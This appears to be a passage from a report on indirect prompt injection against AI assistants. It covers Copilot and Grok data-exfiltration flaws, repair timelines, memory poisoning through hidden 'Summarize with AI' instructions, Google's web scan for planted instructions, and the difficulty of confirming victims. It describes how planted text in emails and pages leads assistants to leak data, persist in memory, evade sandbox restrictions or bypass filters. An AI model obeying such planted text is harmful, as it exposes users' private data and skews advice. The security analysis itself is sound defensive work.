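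Expert Insights' *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Chain Lets Hackers Steal Data* reports that if a user had connected an email account, the exposed data could include whole messages and any passwords in them. The security company Varonis told Microsoft about the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on 18 August 2026. Microsoft told customers in its advisory that they did not need to do anything. Expert Insights found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw.

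Accounts differ on which Copilot was involved. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) refers to an attack, disclosed that week, that took a password from a user's inbox through the enterprise product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. This appears to be the same disclosure, and the government alert is the better source because it names the affected service and type of account. The difference matters to employers because the enterprise assistant can search an organisation's files, which the consumer version normally can't do.

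Researchers at Adversa, an AI security company, also demonstrated a flaw in xAI's chatbot Grok. They prepared a web page that made Grok send out data when a user asked for a summary of the page. Gridinsoft's *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History* lists the data as the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and prompts from that conversation. EchoLeak could reach much more, but prompts about symptoms or debts could still be very sensitive.

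The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions* reports that Adversa notified xAI on 3 June, directly and through its bug bounty programme. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix. Adversa tried again on 4 and 10 August, and the attack still worked on 19 August, 77 days after the first notice. SpaceX, which had bought xAI earlier in the year, didn't respond to The Register.

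Adversa published its findings while the flaw was still unfixed, whereas Aim had waited for Microsoft to fix EchoLeak. Publishing early lets users protect themselves and puts pressure on a slow vendor, but it also informs attackers. Waiting avoids that risk but leaves users unaware of the danger, for about five months in EchoLeak's case.

The August cases also differ from EchoLeak in how the planted text reaches the model. In the Grok demonstration, the user asks for a summary of a particular page, and CoSnitch starts when the user clicks a link. The attacker has to lead someone to the page or link, but doesn't need a retriever to select anything. In this respect, the Grok demonstration resembles experiments in which researchers give the model a document, and it doesn't show how often a search would find the page.

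### ReLeak and the pace of repairs

The team behind EchoLeak joined Cato Networks when Cato bought Aim in September 2025. In December 2026, the team disclosed ReLeak, a set of three ways to take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot (Simonovich, 2026). As with EchoLeak, the attack started with an email that the user didn't have to open.

AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) explains that the email sat in the inbox until the user asked Copilot an ordinary work question and Copilot retrieved it. Although such attacks are usually called "zero-click", ReLeak therefore needed a question from the user and depended on the same retrieval step as the laboratory tests. But a demonstration has to succeed only once, so it doesn't measure how often Copilot would retrieve such an email for the questions workers ask.

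After EchoLeak, Copilot gained abilities such as creating files and running code. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports that each new ability created another way for data to leak, and that Microsoft's defences against injected instructions blocked none of the three attacks. One attack also got around restrictions meant to keep Copilot's code from contacting the outside world. Operators who rely on such restrictions need to test them, and retest them whenever the product gains a feature.

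The table shows how long repairs took. Researchers demonstrated every flaw in it, including Reprompt, an earlier flaw that Varonis found in consumer Copilot and The Next Web describes.

| Flaw | Product | What the user had to do | Vendor told | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | No click needed | Early 2025 | By 11 June 2025 |
| Reprompt | Consumer Copilot | Click a link | August 2025 | January 2026 |
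| CoSnitch | Consumer Copilot | Click a link | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 |
| Grok flaw | Grok | Ask for a summary of a page | 3 June 2026 | Still open on 19 August 2026 |
| ReLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask an ordinary question | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026 |

ReLeak's repairs took between 28 and 109 days, all less than the repair of EchoLeak, Reprompt or CoSnitch. Microsoft may have become quicker at handling such reports, but there are too few cases to establish a trend.

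In June 2026, Varonis also disclosed SearchLeak, another flaw that researchers demonstrated, which could expose emails and authentication codes from the enterprise version of Copilot after one click. Microsoft fixed it. According to The Next Web, Microsoft rated the flaw critical even though its severity score was only 6.5 because the attack required a click.

These disclosures show that repairing one route didn't protect the others. They don't necessarily mean that Copilot became less safe, because more researchers may have been looking for flaws. Faisal quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells AI security products, but the repeated repairs support its point.

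Microsoft made these repairs on its own servers, which protects every customer at once, including those who would have been slow to install an update. But customers have little to inspect. A hospital that used Copilot in 2025, for example, can't test the old version to find out whether its settings left it exposed, so it has to rely on Microsoft's statement that customers were unaffected.

### Planted text that stays in memory

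Some assistants have a persistent memory. They save notes about the user, such as a penicillin allergy, and add them to later conversations. If planted text gets into these notes, it can influence answers long after the user has closed the page or deleted the email it came from.

Varonis demonstrated a version of CoSnitch in which Copilot summarised a web page normally, but text from the page also entered its memory and continued to affect later sessions, according to Expert Insights. The user had no obvious reason to connect a later leak with a page that Copilot had summarised correctly.

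Memory is harder to clean than a shared corpus because each user has a separate store. A vendor's fix can stop new text from getting in, but it doesn't necessarily remove what is already there. The vendor is better placed to find and delete the old notes than a user who doesn't know what to look for.

Companies have already tried to use assistants' memory for marketing. In February, Microsoft (2026) described a growing number of "Summarize with AI" buttons that contained hidden instructions for the user's assistant to remember a company as a trusted source or to recommend that company first. Microsoft counted over 50 different versions of these instructions from 31 companies in 14 industries.

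PYMNTS's *How Hidden Prompts Are Influencing Enterprise AI Systems* lists health among the industries involved, alongside finance and legal services. A clinic that plants a hidden prompt may see it as ordinary promotion, but a patient who later asks an assistant whether an operation is necessary could get an answer that favours the clinic selling it. The prompt needn't contain a false medical statement, so fact-checking wouldn't catch it.

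Microsoft found the texts by reviewing AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days, according to the marketing company Stan Ventures. The sample would have missed buttons that appeared only on websites, so the true number of companies is probably higher. Microsoft counted each different text once, so its figures don't measure how many people clicked, how many assistants saved an instruction or how many recommendations changed.

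### Instructions hidden in web pages

Google searched the public web for attempts at indirect prompt injection, using 2 to 3 billion pages a month from the web archive Common Crawl. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the scan focused on static websites, including blogs, forums and comment sections, and excluded social media.

Software first searched these pages for known patterns of injected instructions. Google's Gemini model then classified the matches, and people reviewed the results, as thenote.app's *AI threats in the wild* summarises. The later steps were necessary because a page may contain such an instruction for innocent reasons, such as quoting it to warn readers about prompt injection.

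The prompt injections Google found on the web included pranks, attempts to promote websites, and malicious instructions to steal data or destroy files. The malicious ones were generally unsophisticated, and Google considered one instruction to delete all of a user's files unlikely to work. In the passage quoted by Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, Google attributes most of what it found to individual website authors who seemed to be experimenting or joking.

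The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. If it kept growing at that rate every three months, it would triple in a year:

1.32⁴ ≈ 3.0

However, three months is too short to support that forecast, and a percentage does not measure the size of the problem. An increase from 100 pages to 132 would be 32%, as would an increase from 100,000 to 132,000.

Google also reports that the page authors weren't using the advanced methods found in recent research. However, the scan searched for known patterns, which a skilled attacker would try to avoid, so it was most likely to find simple and familiar attempts.

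The scan also couldn't have detected planted text without instructions, such as the bixonimania posts or a stranger's home address. Google's results therefore apply mainly to data exfiltration and manipulated recommendations, and hardly at all to false medical advice or planted personal data.

Palo Alto Networks, a security company, searched the data its systems collect for attempts to manipulate AI systems. Its research group, Unit 42, reported the first real-world attempt it had found to use hidden text to get an advert past an AI reviewer. The possible victims are people who see the advert, who may never use an AI assistant.

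The Microsoft, Google and Palo Alto Networks findings can't be added together, because they cover different material and the same company could appear in more than one set. Microsoft examined links in emails, Google examined archived pages, and Palo Alto Networks sees only what its systems encounter. Google's archive doesn't include private documents or hospital records, which an assistant may search far more often than an obscure blog.

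It can also be hard to tell who planted an instruction and why. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that site owners, contributors and adversaries can all put instructions into web content. The same hidden sentence might be a shop's marketing, a commenter's joke or the work of an intruder. Each calls for a different response, so a breakdown by who wrote the instructions and why is more informative than a count of the pages that contain them.

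### Looking for confirmed victims

None of the disclosures described here reports a confirmed victim. Gruss and Microsoft said they had no evidence that EchoLeak had harmed customers, Cato knew of no exploitation of ReLeak, and Gridinsoft describes the Grok case as a controlled proof of concept, not a confirmed mass breach.

Researchers who find a flaw can't normally see what happened in other customers' accounts, so they wouldn't know about most attacks. Microsoft's statement is better informed because the company can examine its own logs. But Microsoft has a commercial reason to reassure customers, and outsiders can't check what it examined.

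A real exposure of Grok conversations in 2025 was much easier to confirm because journalists could read the conversations themselves. Nobody outside the company can do that when an assistant sends data to an attacker's server. Grok's share button created a link to a conversation, and search engines indexed those links. Google alone had indexed more than 370,000 conversations, according to Forbes figures in eWeek's *Grok AI's Share Feature Exposed Thousands of User Chats on Google*. Some contained medical questions, personal details and passwords.

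Users had pressed the share button, apparently without expecting their conversations to appear in search results. No poisoned document caused that exposure, but it shows that an ordinary product feature can expose private data on a larger scale than any attack described here is known to have reached.

In the shared conversations, Grok also gave instructions for making drugs and explosives, but the report doesn't link these answers to planted text. In the closest case involving attacker-prepared content, researchers at Adversa used the technique from their Grok attack to make Gemini produce weapon instructions that its filters would normally block. Google hadn't been told of the attack when The Register reported it. Neither report identifies anyone harmed by such an answer.

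The nearest evidence of false medical advice comes from bixonimania and the health companies in Microsoft's count. Bixonimania reached real products but is not known to have harmed any patient, and the health companies' effect on patients is unknown.

Incident databases can help identify victims, but their labels need checking. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents uses AI-generated summaries, which the OECD says don't represent its official views. OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026) describes Adversa's demonstration as directly linked to harm. It also lists passwords among the stolen data, although Gridinsoft's list for Grok doesn't include them. The mention of passwords may come from the Copilot attack that Ars Technica mentioned in the same article.

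Another entry, OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), refers to over 50 companies, whereas Microsoft counted over 50 texts from 31 companies. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) covers a flaw that Varonis found and Microsoft fixed. Counting such entries as cases of harm would mix demonstrations and attempts with injuries to real people.

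Vulnerability catalogues have a different bias because they record faults in products. An assistant that sends a user's emails to a stranger clearly has a fault. But one that accurately repeats a home address from a public page, or accurately summarises a false medical page, may be working as designed even though it harms someone. This may be one reason why the disclosed flaws mostly concern exfiltration, and the other harms are not necessarily rarer.

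### Why harm may go unrecorded

To confirm a case, an investigator would ideally have the planted text, proof that the assistant received it, the resulting answer or transfer of data, and a person who suffered as a result. Investigators rarely have all four.

When an assistant gives false advice, its answer is often the first piece of evidence to be lost. A patient who asks again a few days later may get a correct answer, because the model's output varies or the search results have changed. Unless the patient saved the original answer, they cannot show it to a doctor or regulator.

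The operator's logs could show whether a poisoned passage caused a harmful answer if they include the retrieved passages, but outsiders can't normally see them. A company that quickly deletes its logs protects its users' privacy but also destroys this evidence.

The planted page may also disappear, because its author can delete it or replace it with harmless text once it has served its purpose. The dates in the bixonimania case could be reconstructed because the preprint server kept its records and the researcher, unlike an attacker, wanted people to study the experiment.

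Exfiltration may leave no sign for the victim to notice. Goldman reports that in EchoLeak, Copilot could hide where its instructions had come from. The victim might also never read the email containing them. If a criminal later used a stolen password, the victim would probably suspect an ordinary phishing email or a breach at another company.

A simple calculation shows how much harm could stay hidden. Suppose that each victim has a 1% chance of becoming a publicly confirmed case, independently of the others. With 100 victims, the chance that none would be confirmed is

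0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37%. With 500 victims, it falls to less than 1%. The 1% is invented, and victims of the same attack wouldn't be independent, since the discovery of one often leads investigators to the rest. Under these assumptions, a lack of confirmed cases would be weak evidence against a hundred scattered victims but fairly strong evidence against many hundreds.
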